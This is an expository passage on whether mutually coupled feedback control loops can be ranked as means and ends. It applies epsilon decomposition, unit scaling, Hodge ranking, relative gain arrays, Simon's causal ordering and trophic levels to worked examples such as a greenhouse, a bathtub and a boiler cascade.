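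The speeds we observe in a connected network may not belong to single loops. *Structured networks and coarse-grained descriptions* (2018) explains that, in consensus networks, each time constant belongs to a pattern of values across the network. For A and B, the time constants of these patterns are about 1.09 and 0.05, close to those of the separate loops. But if both loops had a time constant of 1, the network would have time constants of 1.39 and 0.78. Each would belong to a pattern involving both loops, so neither loop would be the slow one. The timescales that neuroscientists measure in the cortex may not belong to single loops either.

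### Unrolling a cycle in time

We might also order a cycle by drawing a separate node for each loop at each moment. A's reference now affects B's reference a moment later, which affects A's reference a moment after that, so every arrow leads to a later moment and the diagram has no cycles.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues write consensus in this step-by-step form, calculating each unit's next value from the current values. For A and B with steps of 0.05 time units, the equations become

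next r_A = 0.95 r_A + 0.005 r_B + 0.05 b_A

next r_B = 0.8 r_A + b_B

Each node in the unrolled diagram is its own component, so reachability between the nodes is a partial order. But this order only ranks the loops at particular moments. A at the first moment ranks above B at the second, and B at the first moment ranks above A at the second. Ranking the loops themselves would require merging all the nodes for A into one and all the nodes for B into another, which would restore the cycle.

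The unrolled diagram can still show how a particular change spread. If we raise A's own standard, A's reference changes one moment later and B's changes the moment after that. But if we raise B's own standard instead, B's reference changes first.

We also can't ignore the arrow from B to A just because its weight is small. In one step, a change in A's reference affects B 160 times as much as the same change in B's reference affects A, the same ratio as for a brief displacement. But a lasting change in B's own standard raises B's reference and pushes A a little further at every step. A keeps 95% of the accumulated change from one step to the next and gets back another 0.4% through B, so the total effect on A approaches 0.005/(1 − 0.954) = 0.109. This is the same effect that B's own standard had on A before we unrolled the cycle.

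## Does a difference in strength put them in order?

Loops A and B set each other's reference signals. Raising A's reference by 1 raises B's by 0.8, while raising B's by 1 raises A's by only 0.1. Since A's effect on B is eight times B's effect on A, it seems reasonable to ignore the weaker effect and rank A above B. Most of us would likewise say that a manager sets the goals, even though an employee may sometimes change the manager's aims.

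Engineers often ignore weak couplings and have a systematic method for doing so. This method is unreliable for ranking goals when two loops control different kinds of quantity, such as a temperature and a humidity, because which of their coupling weights is larger then depends on the units.

### What it costs to drop an arrow

Without the 0.1 arrow, the equations for the pair become

r_A = b_A

r_B = b_B + 0.8 b_A

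A's response to its own standard now falls from 1.087 to 1, and its response to B's standard falls from 0.109 to 0. B's response to A's standard falls from 0.870 to 0.8, and its response to its own standard falls from 1.087 to 1. If both standards are 10, A settles at 10 instead of 11.96, and B at 18 instead of 19.57.

Errors of 16% and 8% may be acceptable in a rough prediction. But we wanted to know whether B's goal helps to set A's, and the 0.109 was the evidence that it does. The simplified equations rank A above B only because we removed B's effect on A's goal.

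Dropping an arrow with a small weight can also have a large effect. If the arrow from A to B had a weight of 9, the loop product would be 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and A's response to its own standard would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Dropping the 0.1 arrow would cut this response to 1.

### Epsilon decomposition

Sezer and Šiljak (1986) developed a method for dividing a large system into weakly coupled groups, in *Nested ε-decompositions and clustering of complex systems*. Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter (2025), in *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control*, describe it for a whole control system, including its inputs and outputs. Applied to a control graph, it works as follows:

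1. Write the coupling weights in a table and choose a threshold, ε.
2. Ignore every weight whose size is ε or less.
3. Put two loops in the same group if the remaining arrows connect them, whichever way the arrows point.
4. Reorder the table so that the members of each group are next to each other. Every weight between different groups is now ε or less.
5. Raise ε and repeat. Ignoring more arrows can split a group but never merge two, so each new grouping fits inside the previous one.

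Once epsilon decomposition has set the small couplings to zero, the groups are the largest sets of nodes that the remaining arrows connect if we ignore their direction. These are called weakly connected components, where "weakly" refers to the direction of the arrows, not their strength. No arrows run between the groups in either direction, so epsilon decomposition doesn't put them in order.

Epsilon decomposition never ranks A above B. If ε is at least 0.1 but less than 0.8, the stronger arrow connects the two loops, so they stay in one group. If ε is 0.8 or more, they form two groups with no arrow between them. The method keeps the weak arrow as long as the loops share a group. In an example from EPSD, a program for epsilon decomposition, the threshold is 0.2 after each row is divided by its largest entry. An entry of 0.32 in a row whose largest entry is 3.40 falls below this threshold,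 but it stays because it lies inside a group.

To get an order, we would have to use strongly connected components in step 3. Another of Tarjan's algorithms, which Duff and Kaya (2013) describe in *Preconditioners based on strong subgraphs*, adds arrows one at a time and records in a tree when each set of nodes becomes strongly connected. If we add the strongest arrows first, the tree shows the components at every threshold. Duff and Kaya use the components to solve large sets of equations faster, and can arrange the components in block triangular form, in which influence between them runs only one way.

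We can compare the two versions on the six-loop network. Suppose its weights are 0.5 for 1→2, 0.8 for 2→3, 0.6 for 3→4, 0.1 for 4→2, 0.4 for 3→5 and 0.3 for 6→5. The table shows what happens as we remove the arrows one by one, starting with the weakest.

| Latest arrow removed | Groups in epsilon decomposition | Pairs ranked with strongly connected components |
|---|---|---|
| none | all six loops together | 8 |
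| 4→2 | all six loops together | 10 |
| 6→5 | {1,2,3,4,5}, {6} | 9 |
| 3→5 | {1,2,3,4}, {5}, {6} | 6 |
| 1→2 | {2,3,4}, {1}, {5}, {6} | 3 |
| 3→4 | {2,3}, {1}, {4}, {5}, {6} | 1 |
| 2→3 | six single loops | 0 |

Removing 4→2 turns the cycle into a ranked chain, just as overlooking that arrow did earlier. The strong version also loses a correct ranking. Loop 4 reached loop 5 only through loop 2, so it no longer ranks above loop 5. Raising the threshold further removes more of the network's original order.

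Epsilon decomposition is meant to make controllers easier to design, and it does this well. Riccardi and colleagues report that it divided a model of Barcelona's drinking water network into three parts. Controlling the parts separately performed less than 2% worse than using a single central controller and cut computing time by up to 35%.

The choice of threshold matters even there. Zečević and Šiljak (2005), in *A decomposition-based control strategy for large, sparse dynamic systems*, combined the method with another way of dividing a system and tested the combination on a system with 55 variables. Raising the threshold ε from 0.1 to 0.35 gave smaller groups and an easier calculation. But with fully separate controllers, the design then guaranteed stability only for uncertain effects up to 0.05, down from 0.21.

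### Changing the units

Suppose A controls the temperature of a greenhouse in degrees Celsius, and B controls its humidity in percentage points. Warm air dries the plants, so each extra degree in the temperature reference adds 0.8 points to the humidity reference. Moisture in damp air can condense on the leaves, so each extra point in the humidity reference adds 0.1 °C to the temperature reference.

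We could also write humidity as a fraction, so that 60% becomes 0.6. An increase of 1 °C then adds 0.008 to the humidity reference, while an increase of 1 in humidity would add 10 °C to the temperature reference. By these numbers, B moves A 1,250 times as much as A moves B, so the ranking has reversed even though only the unit for humidity has changed.

If we make B's unit c times as large, the weight from A to B becomes 0.8/c and the weight from B to A becomes 0.1c. Their product is 0.08 for any c. If c is √8, both weights are about 0.283. If c is 8, the weights swap, so A moves B by 0.1 and B moves A by 0.8.

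The swap shows that no rule based only on the two coupling weights, however it combines them, can rank either loop above the other and give the same answer in all units. If such a rule ranked A above B in the original units, it would have to rank B above A after the swap, because the loops have exchanged weights. The change of units would then have changed the rule's answer, which contradicts the assumption that the answer is the same in all units.

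De Prada warns in lecture slides that a table of steady-state gains is a poor measure of interaction, partly because the gains depend on the units. MathWorks' *Scaling State-Space Models* gives the example of a model with one variable in light years and another in millimetres. Such a model has both very large and very small entries, which can lead to wrong results.

Finney and Heck (1996), in *Matrix scaling for large-scale system decomposition*, show that scaling also affects epsilon decomposition, and conclude that a system is properly scaled for this decomposition when it is max-balanced. A network is max-balanced if, for every division of its nodes into two sets, the strongest arrow from the first set to the second is exactly as strong as the strongest arrow back. Schneider and Schneider (1991), in *Max-balancing weighted directed graphs and matrix scaling*, prove that every strongly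 connected network has exactly one such scaling, apart from multiplying all the units by the same factor.

For A and B, this scaling makes both weights 0.283, so neither arrow is weaker. In larger components too, if we max-balance the component and then drop its weak arrows, any set of loops that keeps an arrow to the remaining loops also keeps at least one arrow from them, so influence between the set and the rest never becomes one-way. A threshold may split the component into separate groups, but each group is still strongly connected and none ranks above another. In the cycle {2,3,4}, with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, max-balancing makes all three weights about 0.363, so any threshold removes all of them or none.

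This means that the strong version of epsilon decomposition ranks the members of a component only if we choose units other than the max-balanced ones, and we would need a reason for that choice. It doesn't prove that the members are equal, because max-balancing is only one choice of units.

### Cycle products and the Hodge decomposition

We can work out exactly what a change of units does in a larger network. Let w_ij be the weight of the arrow from loop j to loop i, and multiply all the numbers for loop i by a factor k_i. Then

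new w_ij = (k_i/k_j) w_ij

If arrows run both ways between i and j, we can divide this by the matching equation for w_ji and take logarithms:

log|new w_ij/new w_ji| = log|w_ij/w_ji| + 2 log k_i − 2 log k_j

The change of units adds the difference between two freely chosen values, one for each loop, to the logarithm of each ratio. A ranking based on the ratios gives each loop a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match these logarithms as closely as possible. Changing the units can therefore shift each score by any amount and put the loops in any order.

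Changing units doesn't change the product of the weights round a cycle, because each factor k appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Engel and Schneider (1980), in *Matrices Diagonally Similar to a Symmetric Matrix*, quote a theorem about tables of weights in which every arrow lies on a cycle. One such table can be rescaled into another exactly when every cycle has the same product in both. (The theorem also allows negative factors, which reverse the direction of a scale.) So any fact about the weights in a component that holds in all units must follow from its cycle products.

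*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the Hodge decomposition to extract an overall ranking of items, such as films, from many pairwise comparisons that may contain cycles. It splits the comparisons into two parts. The first consists of differences between scores, one score per item, and these scores give the ranking. The second consists of preferences that form cycles. A least-squares calculation finds the scores that make this cyclic part as small as possible.

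Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the circular part is large, the data may have no sensible overall order. They also separate circles of three items from longer ones, because disagreement can be local. For example, food lovers might disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all might prefer the second group to the first.

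We can apply the same method to three loops that each affect the other two. The table uses base-2 logarithms, so a value of 1 means the first effect is twice the second. To get the new units, we halve loop 1's unit and double loop 3's.

| Effects compared | Original units | Logarithm of ratio | New units | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 2, and 2 on 1 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
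| 2 on 3, and 3 on 2 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 on 1, and 1 on 3 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 and 0.05 | 3 |

The logarithms add up to 3 in both sets of units, so the circular part is 1 for each pair. Subtracting the circular part from the original logarithms leaves 1, 1 and −2, which match scores of 1, 0 and −1 for loops 1, 2 and 3. In the new units, the same subtraction leaves −1, −1 and 2, so the scores are −1, 0 and 1. Changing the units therefore moves loop 1 from the top of the order to the bottom.

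The units determine the part that Jiang and colleagues use as the ranking. The part they treat as inconsistency is the only one that no change of units can affect. It shows that influence is stronger around the cycle 1→2→3→1, where the product is 0.016, than in the reverse direction, where it is 0.002. But it doesn't rank any of the three loops above the others, because each has the same position in the cycle.

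The certificate doesn't detect this problem. Two loops can't have a circular part, so A and B would get a perfect certificate in any units, whichever ranked higher. A small circular part shows that the comparisons are consistent with one another, but not that they are meaningful. The problem matters less for films, because a viewer rates them all on the same scale of one to five stars. *Beyond symmetrization* (2024) relates the method to several other rankings, including one based on trophic levels, which ecologists use to place species in a food web.

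### Choosing a common unit

One reply is that we could replace degrees and percentage points with a common scale by measuring each variable against, for example, its normal working range, the noise in its sensor, or the cost of an error.

For the greenhouse, this means deciding how many points of humidity count as equal to one degree. If it is less than 2.83, A has the larger effect and ranks above B, and if it is more, B ranks above A. The table's figures for the three choices are invented but plausible.

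| Basis for comparison | Amounts treated as equal | Points per degree | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working range | 10 °C and 40 points | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Sensor noise | 0.2 °C and 0.4 points | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| Cost of an error | 1 °C and 5 points | 5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | B |

Working ranges are useful for asking how far one loop can push the other, and noise is useful for asking which effects we could detect. But neither question is about which goal serves the other. If we replaced the humidity sensor with one twice as noisy, the noise row would put B on top, even though neither loop's goal had changed.

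Costs reflect how much each goal matters, but using them as the unit ranks the loops by how much each can help or harm the other's goal. Suppose errors in humidity become ten times as costly, so that an error of one degree costs as much as an error of half a point. The effect of A on B becomes 1.6 and the effect of B on A becomes 0.05. A now ranks far above B, so the humidity goal has moved down the ranking because it became more important.

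*Topological Analysis of Seizure-Induced Changes in Brain Hierarchy Through Effective Connectivity* (El-Yaagoubi, Chung and Ombao, 2024) in effect uses noise as the common unit. It tests whether each signal influences each of the others after a short delay. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no influence, and the weight of an arrow is 1 minus the average p-value. The method then ranks the signals by applying the Hodge decomposition to the net influence between each pair. In simulations with five signals, it recovered a simple hierarchy, but the rankings fluctuated when the influences formed a cycle.

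These weights depend on the amount of data, though not on the units of the signals. With enough data, even a weak influence has a p-value close to zero. Both arrows between A and B would then have weights close to 1, so the difference between them would almost disappear.

Sometimes two variables already share an everyday unit, but this may not help us rank the goals. The runner's targets were 4 hours of running a week and 8 hours of sleep a night. If we measure both in hours a week, an extra hour of running adds 3.5 hours to the sleep target, while an extra hour of sleep adds only 0.057 hours to the running target, so running ranks far above sleep. If we instead compare the share of each target that comes from the other goal, sleep ranks above running, because sleep supplies 80% of the running target and running supplies 25% of the sleep target. An hour of running and an hour of sleep take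 the same time, but they may not be equal in any other way that matters to the runner.

A difference in strength is more convincing if the ranking is the same for every reasonable choice of unit. Suppose the weight from B to A in the greenhouse were 0.00001 instead of 0.1. B would rank above A only if we counted one degree as equal to more than 283 points of humidity, which makes no sense because humidity can't exceed 100%. We could then say, without worrying much about units, that A influences B far more than B influences A. The difference would still be one of degree, because B's standard would still slightly affect A. Only a weight of zero stays the same in all units, which is why the order of the condensation never depends on units.

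### The relative gain array

Control engineers also have a measure of interaction that doesn't depend on units, the relative gain array, which Edgar Bristol introduced in 1966. The textbook chapter *Interaction* explains that it compares how strongly an input affects an output when the other output is uncontrolled and when it is perfectly controlled. The comparison matters because a second controller can change how the first one works. In one of the chapter's examples, strengthening the second controller reduces the steady-state gain in the first loop and eventually makes it negative.

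We can treat A's and B's own standards as inputs and their references as outputs. If we raise A's own standard by 1 and leave B's alone, A's reference rises by 1.087. If we also adjust B's own standard to keep B's reference constant, no change returns through B, so A's reference rises by exactly 1. The relative gain is the ratio of these two responses, 1.087. The calculation for B gives the same value, because both ratios equal 1/(1 − 0.08) and depend only on the loop product.

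The full array for the pair is

| | A's own standard | B's own standard |
|---|---|---|
| A's reference | 1.087 | −0.087 |
| B's reference | −0.087 | 1.087 |

Every row and column of a relative gain array adds up to 1, so with two loops the first entry determines the other three, and both loops have the same relative gain. Riccardi and colleagues describe a newer version that averages each response over a chosen timescale, but its rows and columns also add up to 1, so it can't distinguish between two loops either.

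Engineers use the array to decide which input should control which output. A relative gain close to 1 suggests that other loops will hardly interfere. *Multivariable Feedback Control* describes the array as a measure of two-way interaction. Our example shows why it can't measure which direction of influence is stronger.

In larger networks, loops can have different relative gains. The three loops in the Hodge example have relative gains of 1.088, 1.111 and 1.088. Loop 2 has the largest because more of the feedback passes through it. But reversing every arrow in that network while keeping its weight would swap means and ends and leave all three relative gains unchanged.

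## Can a cycle in the wiring be an order at equilibrium?

We could not rank loops A and B, which set each other's reference signals, by speed or strength. We can instead wait until the network settles, write down the equations that then hold, and see in what order we can solve them. A quantity we calculate early does not depend on the ones we calculate later.

This approach can turn a cycle of influences into a strict order, as it does for a cascade whose outer loop has the right kind of controller. But when two loops set each other's references, we usually still have to solve for both together.

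### Simon's causal ordering

The economist Herbert Simon introduced this approach, causal ordering, in 1953. It needs a set of equations and a list of the quantities that come from outside the system. The list matters because an equation alone doesn't show which quantity depends on which. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of an equation that sets a room's temperature equal to a thermometer's reading. If the temperature comes from outside, the reading depends on it. Treating the reading as the outside quantity makes the temperature depend on the reading, which makes sense only if the thermometer is stuck and someone heats the room to match it.

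Simon's procedure looks for the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solves it, and repeats this with the remaining equations. Finding these groups directly can take impractically long in a large system. Blom and colleagues prove that a faster method always gives the same result. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, describe essentially these steps:

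1. Draw a node for each equation and each unknown, and link each unknown to every equation that contains it.
2. Match each equation with one of its unknowns, so that every unknown has exactly one equation.
3. Draw an arrow from each equation to its matched unknown. Draw arrows to the equation from any other unknowns it contains.
4. Find the strongly connected components of this graph, for example with Tarjan's algorithm. Put each component into a cluster, together with the matched partners of its members.
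5. Draw an arrow from an unknown to another cluster if an equation in that cluster contains it. Do the same for the quantities from outside.

We can solve the clusters one after another, but we have to solve the equations within each cluster together. Step 2 may allow several matchings, but they all lead to the same clusters. The clusters are partially ordered, like the components in a condensation.

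### The bathtub

Iwasaki and Simon applied causal ordering to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. While the water level is changing, the influences form a cycle in which the depth sets the pressure at the drain, the pressure sets the outflow, and the outflow changes the depth.

Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, describes the tub with three equations that hold once the level is steady:

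1. outflow = inflow
2. outflow = drain size × √pressure
3. pressure = gravity × depth

Inflow, drain size and gravity are set from outside the system. The outflow is the only unknown in equation 1, so we have to match it to that equation. That leaves the pressure for equation 2 and the depth for equation 3. Inflow therefore determines outflow, outflow and drain size determine pressure, and pressure and gravity determine depth. The arrows between the unknowns run from outflow to pressure to depth, without a cycle. If the inflow is 6, the drain size 2 and gravity 1, in suitable units, the outflow is 6, the pressure 9 and the depth 9.

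This order is the reverse of the one in which the water acts, because the depth changes at a rate proportional to inflow minus outflow, whatever the depth is. Setting this rate to zero gives an equation that doesn't contain the depth, so the equation determines the outflow instead.

Blom and Mooij (2020), in *Robustness of Model Predictions under Extension*, call a variable self-regulating if we can solve its own equilibrium equation for it. Pressure and outflow are self-regulating, but depth isn't. If all three were, we could match each with its own equation, and the arrows at equilibrium would form the same cycle as the influences while the system is changing.

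### Perfect adaptation

Suppose we widen the drain from 2 to 3. The outflow jumps from 6 to 9, which is more than the inflow, so the level falls. When the depth reaches 4, the outflow is back at 6 and the level stops falling. Blom and Mooij call this perfect adaptation, meaning that a variable responds to a lasting change at first, then returns to its original value.

We can predict perfect adaptation by applying causal ordering twice, once to the equations of motion and once to the equilibrium equations. The ordering of the equations of motion puts depth, pressure and outflow in one cluster, so the drain size affects all three. At equilibrium, no path leads from the drain size to the outflow, so the effect on the outflow must be temporary. Blom and Mooij prove that this test works if every path in the ordering of the equations of motion represents a real effect. That condition could fail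 if two effects cancelled. The test also misses some systems that adapt perfectly.

They apply the idea to a chain of proteins in living cells. RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK inhibits RAS. In their model, the reactions that switch ERK on and off run at rates that hardly depend on how much ERK is active. ERK therefore drops out of its own equilibrium equation, just as depth did. The equilibrium order is MEK, RAF, RAS, ERK, so a lasting change in the outside signal that activates RAS has a lasting effect only on ERK.

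The model also predicts that a drug that weakens MEK's effect on ERK will change the levels of active RAF and MEK. In Sachs and colleagues' published data, such a drug raised both levels and lowered ERK. In a one-way chain from RAF to MEK to ERK, the drug would change only ERK. But the evidence for the feedback model is mixed, because the model also predicts a link between MEK and ERK levels that the data don't show. Blom and Mooij don't claim that the model is realistic.

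Their warning about inferring causes from systems at equilibrium doesn't depend on whether the model is right. When they simulated the model and applied a standard method for finding causes to the equilibrium data, it returned MEK as a cause of RAF, even though RAF activates MEK in the model's wiring.

### A cascade at equilibrium

A controller with integral action behaves like the depth of the bathtub. Its equilibrium equation is just that the error equals zero, so the controller's output doesn't appear in it.

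Suppose a boiler heats water that flows through a long pipe to a tap. Loop A senses the temperature at the tap, p_A, and its own standard, b_A, is 40 °C. It uses integral action to set the reference of loop B, r_B. Loop B controls the temperature at the boiler, p_B, and also has integral action. The pipe changes the temperature by d, which is −5 °C because the water cools on the way. In the signal graph, r_B affects p_B, p_B affects p_A, and p_A affects r_B, which is a cycle. At equilibrium,

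p_A = b_A

p_A = p_B + d

p_B = r_B

The first equation gives p_A = 40. The second then gives p_B = b_A − d = 45, and the third gives r_B = 45. This order has no cycle, and A's standard comes first. If frost increases the heat loss to 14 °C, the boiler's temperature and reference rise to 54 °C, but the tap's temperature returns to 40 °C, so it adapts perfectly to the weather.

This agrees with the control graph, whose only arrow runs from A to B, but causal ordering gives an order without leaving out the arrows for sensing.

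Loop B may also have its own standard, b_B, so that r_B = b_B + u, where u is A's output. This equation determines u, which comes last in the order, so changing b_B has a lasting effect only on u. The same happened in the heated house when the room loop had integral action.

The order depends on A's integral action. Suppose A instead adds 4 °C to B's reference for every degree by which the tap is too cold, and B's own standard is 40 °C. The first equation is then replaced by

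r_B = 40 + 4(40 − p_A)

Each equation now contains two of the three unknowns, so we have to solve all three together. The boiler settles at 44 °C and the tap at 39 °C. Raising B's own standard by 5 °C would warm both by 1 °C. However, loop B doesn't need integral action. If the boiler always settled at 90% of its reference, A would raise the reference to 50 °C to get the 45 °C it needs.

As in the signal graph, coming first in this order doesn't make something a goal. The bathtub, for example, has a strict order but no goals. Causal ordering can show that B's reference depends on A's standard, but we still need to know which quantities are references before we can say that B serves A.

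### Two loops that set each other's references

Now suppose that B also helps set A's reference, by adding 0.1 °C for every degree at the boiler. The equilibrium equations become

p_A = b_A + 0.1 p_B

p_A = p_B + d

p_B = r_B

The first two equations both contain p_A and p_B. We can match the first with p_A and the second with p_B, or the other way round, but the arrows form a cycle in both cases. We therefore have to solve the two equations together, which gives

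p_B = (b_A − d)/0.9

With a standard of 40 °C and a heat loss of 5 °C, the boiler settles at 50 °C and the tap at 45 °C. If the loss rises to 14 °C, the boiler settles at 60 °C and the tap at 46 °C. The tap no longer adapts perfectly, because a hotter boiler raises A's goal.

In this example, causal ordering removes the cycle from sensing but not the one from mutual reference-setting. B's own standard still has no lasting effect on either temperature, because A's integral action compensates for any change in it. This difference between the two standards doesn't put A's goal above B's, because A's goal still depends on the boiler's temperature. Causal ordering also puts the references of the earlier pair, whose coupling weights were 0.1 and 0.8, in one cluster.

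Mooij uses supply and demand as an example of a cluster with several unknowns. The quantity supplied rises with the price, the quantity demanded falls with it, and the two quantities must be equal. Suppose supply is 10 + 2 × price and demand is 70 − price. The price is then 20 and both quantities are 50. We have to solve for the three numbers together, and a shift in either supply or demand changes all three.

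Mutual reference-setting can disappear at equilibrium if one of the signals is zero there. Suppose B lowers A's reference by 0.5 °C for every degree by which the boiler is below its reference, and otherwise leaves A's reference unchanged. The control graph has arrows both ways, but B's integral action brings its error to zero. At equilibrium, A's reference therefore equals A's own standard, and we again get a strict order with A first. The algorithm finds this order only if we treat B's error as a separate unknown.

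### Which equation to replace

To predict what happens when someone fixes a variable at a chosen value, we also need to know which equation stops holding. Standard causal models tie each variable to one equation, so "set the depth to 4" always means replacing the equation for depth. Mooij proposes bipartite graphical causal models, which have separate nodes for variables and equations. An intervention in such a model specifies a variable, a value and the equation to replace.

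In the bathtub, with an inflow of 6 and a drain size of 2, there are three ways to fix the depth at 4:

| Way of fixing the depth | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down so that it overflows at that height | outflow = inflow | 4 | 4 |
| Block the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow | outflow = drain size × √pressure | 6 | 4 |
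| Seal the tub at that height and fill it completely | pressure = gravity × depth | 6 | 9 |

Cutting the tub down reverses the equilibrium order, so that depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Some other combinations of variable and equation have no solution. For example, if we replace the drain equation with a fixed outflow, that outflow will generally conflict with the inflow.

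We can do the same with the original cascade, in which B doesn't affect A's reference. Suppose we want the boiler at 60 °C. If we disconnect A and set B's reference to 60 °C by hand, the tap settles at 55 °C, and the order runs from B's reference to the boiler to the tap. If we instead let the pipe lose 20 °C, A raises the boiler to 60 °C and the tap stays at 40 °C. If we bypass B and hold the boiler at 60 °C with a separate heater, there is no equilibrium, because the tap is 15 °C too hot and A keeps lowering a reference that no longer has any effect.

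The equilibrium order therefore depends on the particular set of equations, and replacing one of them can reverse it. The cutting test had a similar problem, because cutting an arrow changed the network we wanted to rank.

Bipartite models also show what stays the same when conditions change. Moving a collection of bathtubs to Mars would change their depths at equilibrium, but not their pressures or outflows. Mooij notes that engineers already reason in a similar way when they use the modelling language Modelica. They write equations without specifying which variable each one determines, and the software works this out.

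### When the equilibrium order fails

Causal ordering uses only which variables each equation contains, so it can order an equilibrium that the system never reaches. Suppose each degree at the boiler adds 1.2 °C to A's reference instead of 0.1 °C. The clusters stay the same, but the solution becomes p_B = 45/(−0.2) = −225 °C. The loop product is now 1.2, so in reality A would keep increasing the demand for heat until the boiler reached its limit.

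Blom and colleagues assume that a system has one equilibrium and settles there, both before and after any change. The two ideal robot arms violate this assumption because they can rest at any angle they share.

Leaving a loop out of the equations can also change the order. Blom and Mooij show this with a model of a viral infection, in which the body produces the cells that the virus infects. The table shows which numbers change at equilibrium if the body produces more of these cells.

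| Model | Uninfected cells | Infected cells |
|---|---|---|
| No immune response | no change | change |
| One immune response | change | no change |
| Several immune responses | change | change |

Without an immune response, the infection is steady only at one number of uninfected cells, where new infections balance deaths. An immune response adds a feedback loop that is steady only at one number of infected cells. Blom and Mooij prove that adding equations can't remove an existing effect if every variable, old and new, is self-regulating. But a controller's output isn't self-regulating under integral action, so this guarantee doesn't cover our cascade.

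The result also depends on how we write the equations. For the two loops that set each other's references, we could replace the first equation with the solution for p_B, p_B = (b_A − d)/0.9. This equation contains p_B but not p_A, so the algorithm would put the boiler before the tap. We could just as well replace the first equation with p_A = (b_A − 0.1d)/0.9, and the algorithm would put the tap first. Both versions have the same solution as the original equations.

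To avoid this, each equation must describe a separate mechanism, as Mooij requires. The two replacement equations don't, because each combines A's controller with the pipe. Treating B's error as a separate unknown was legitimate because B's comparator calculates it. Blom and Mooij find that rewriting equations can also help, since their test detects the perfect adaptation of an enzyme reaction only after the equations are rewritten.

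Even when the order is correct, it doesn't describe how the system reaches equilibrium. Suppose the heat loss in the original cascade suddenly rises from 5 °C to 14 °C. The tap falls from 40 °C to 31 °C, A raises B's reference, and the boiler warms until the tap is back at 40 °C. During this adjustment, the tap and boiler temperatures affect each other, so they belong to one cluster in the equations of motion. If the heat loss keeps changing before the loops can settle, the temperatures may never follow the equilibrium order.

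## Can an order be read off the wiring of a brain or a trained network?

Causal ordering needs an equation for each mechanism, which we rarely have for a brain or a trained network. We may still have a wiring diagram, such as a map of which neurons connect to which. Network scientists have two common ways to rank the nodes of a diagram with cycles. One is to find the order in which the fewest arrows point backward. The other is to assign each node a number, its trophic level, so that the arrows lead upward as consistently as possible.

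Both methods produce a ranking for almost any network, but neither shows whether a connection sets a reference signal. Inside a cycle, they either leave the loops tied or rank them by criteria that may have nothing to do with which goal serves which.

### Removing the fewest arrows

Deleting enough arrows from a network removes every cycle, and the remaining arrows put the nodes in a partial order. The smallest set of arrows whose deletion does this is the minimum feedback arc set. Zhao and Zhou (2016), in *Feedback arcs and node hierarchy in directed networks*, explain that finding this set is equivalent to finding the best order, because the arrows to delete are the ones that point backward in that order.

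No known method solves this problem quickly for every large network, so researchers use approximations. *DAGGER* (2026), a paper on designing networks that briefly amplify a signal, describes a simple one. The method takes a node that sends out much more weight than it receives and puts it at the front, or takes a node that receives much more than it sends and puts it at the back. It then repeats this with the remaining nodes. In the six-loop network, this puts loops 1 and 6 at the front and loop 5 at the back. That leaves the cycle 2→3→4→2, where each loop has one arrow in and one out, so the method has to choose arbitrarily.

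An exact method can't do better, because deleting any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle. The three possible deletions give the orders 2, 3, 4; 3, 4, 2; and 4, 2, 3, so each loop comes first once and last once. The cutting test gave the same three chains.

Applied to all six loops at once, the method also loses rankings that condensation gets right. Of the 720 ways to list six loops, 59 leave only one arrow pointing backward. Some of these put loop 3 above loop 1, because deleting 2→3 removes the only path from loop 1 to loop 3. All 59 lists rank only three pairs the same way, compared with the eight pairs ranked by condensation: loop 1 above loop 2, loop 3 above loop 5, and loop 6 above loop 5. It is therefore better to find the components first and look for a best order only inside each one, which keeps all eight rankings, although the cycle still has three equally good orders.

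Zhao and Zhou applied the method to several real networks, including the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 297 neurons and 2,359 connections, 1,951 of them one-way. The best orders they found left about 70 one-way connections pointing backward. When they gave the one-way connections random directions, the best orders left about 405 pointing backward. The worm's neurons are therefore much closer to a one-way order than chance would explain.

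The other 408 connections form 204 pairs that run both ways, and one connection in each pair must point backward in any order. In total, about 274 connections, or 12%, point backward.

A Florida food web gave an even clearer result. Its largest component contains 103 of its 128 nodes, so condensation orders little of it, yet only six of its 2,044 one-way arrows have to point backward. In the worm's metabolic network, by contrast, 555 arrows pointed backward, compared with about 315 with random directions.

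Zhao and Zhou ran their search 200 times on each network. The sets of backward arrows were almost the same size each time but usually had different members. Most arrows never appeared in a set, while a few appeared in almost all of them. If a wiring diagram might contain errors, those few arrows are worth checking first, since a single false arrow can merge many components. But if they are real, they still affect the network after they are deleted from the diagram.

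The size of the minimum set is also one of four parts of the Csikos score described earlier, which is called "DAG-ness" after directed acyclic graphs, or networks without cycles. The other three are the share of arrows that point forward, the size of the largest component, and how fast the number of paths grows with their length. The four parts average 0.69 for our six-loop network.

A network of just two loops that set each other's references scores 0.75, because two parts of the score leave out arrows that run both ways. This assumes that a network with no arrows left counts as free of cycles. The two loops therefore score as more ordered than the six, even though neither of the two ranks above the other.

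### Trophic levels

In a food web, trophic levels put plants below herbivores and herbivores below carnivores. The traditional definition needs at least one node that no arrow enters, so it fails for an isolated cycle. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, give a definition that works for any network. Let w(m→n) be the weight of the arrow from node m to node n, and let hₙ be the level of node n. The levels are the numbers that minimise

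F = Σ w(m→n) (hₙ − hₘ − 1)² / Σ w(m→n)

where each sum covers all the arrows. The ideal is for every arrow to climb exactly one level. Setting the derivative for each node to zero gives one linear equation per node:

uₙhₙ − Σ (w(m→n) + w(n→m)) hₘ = vₙ

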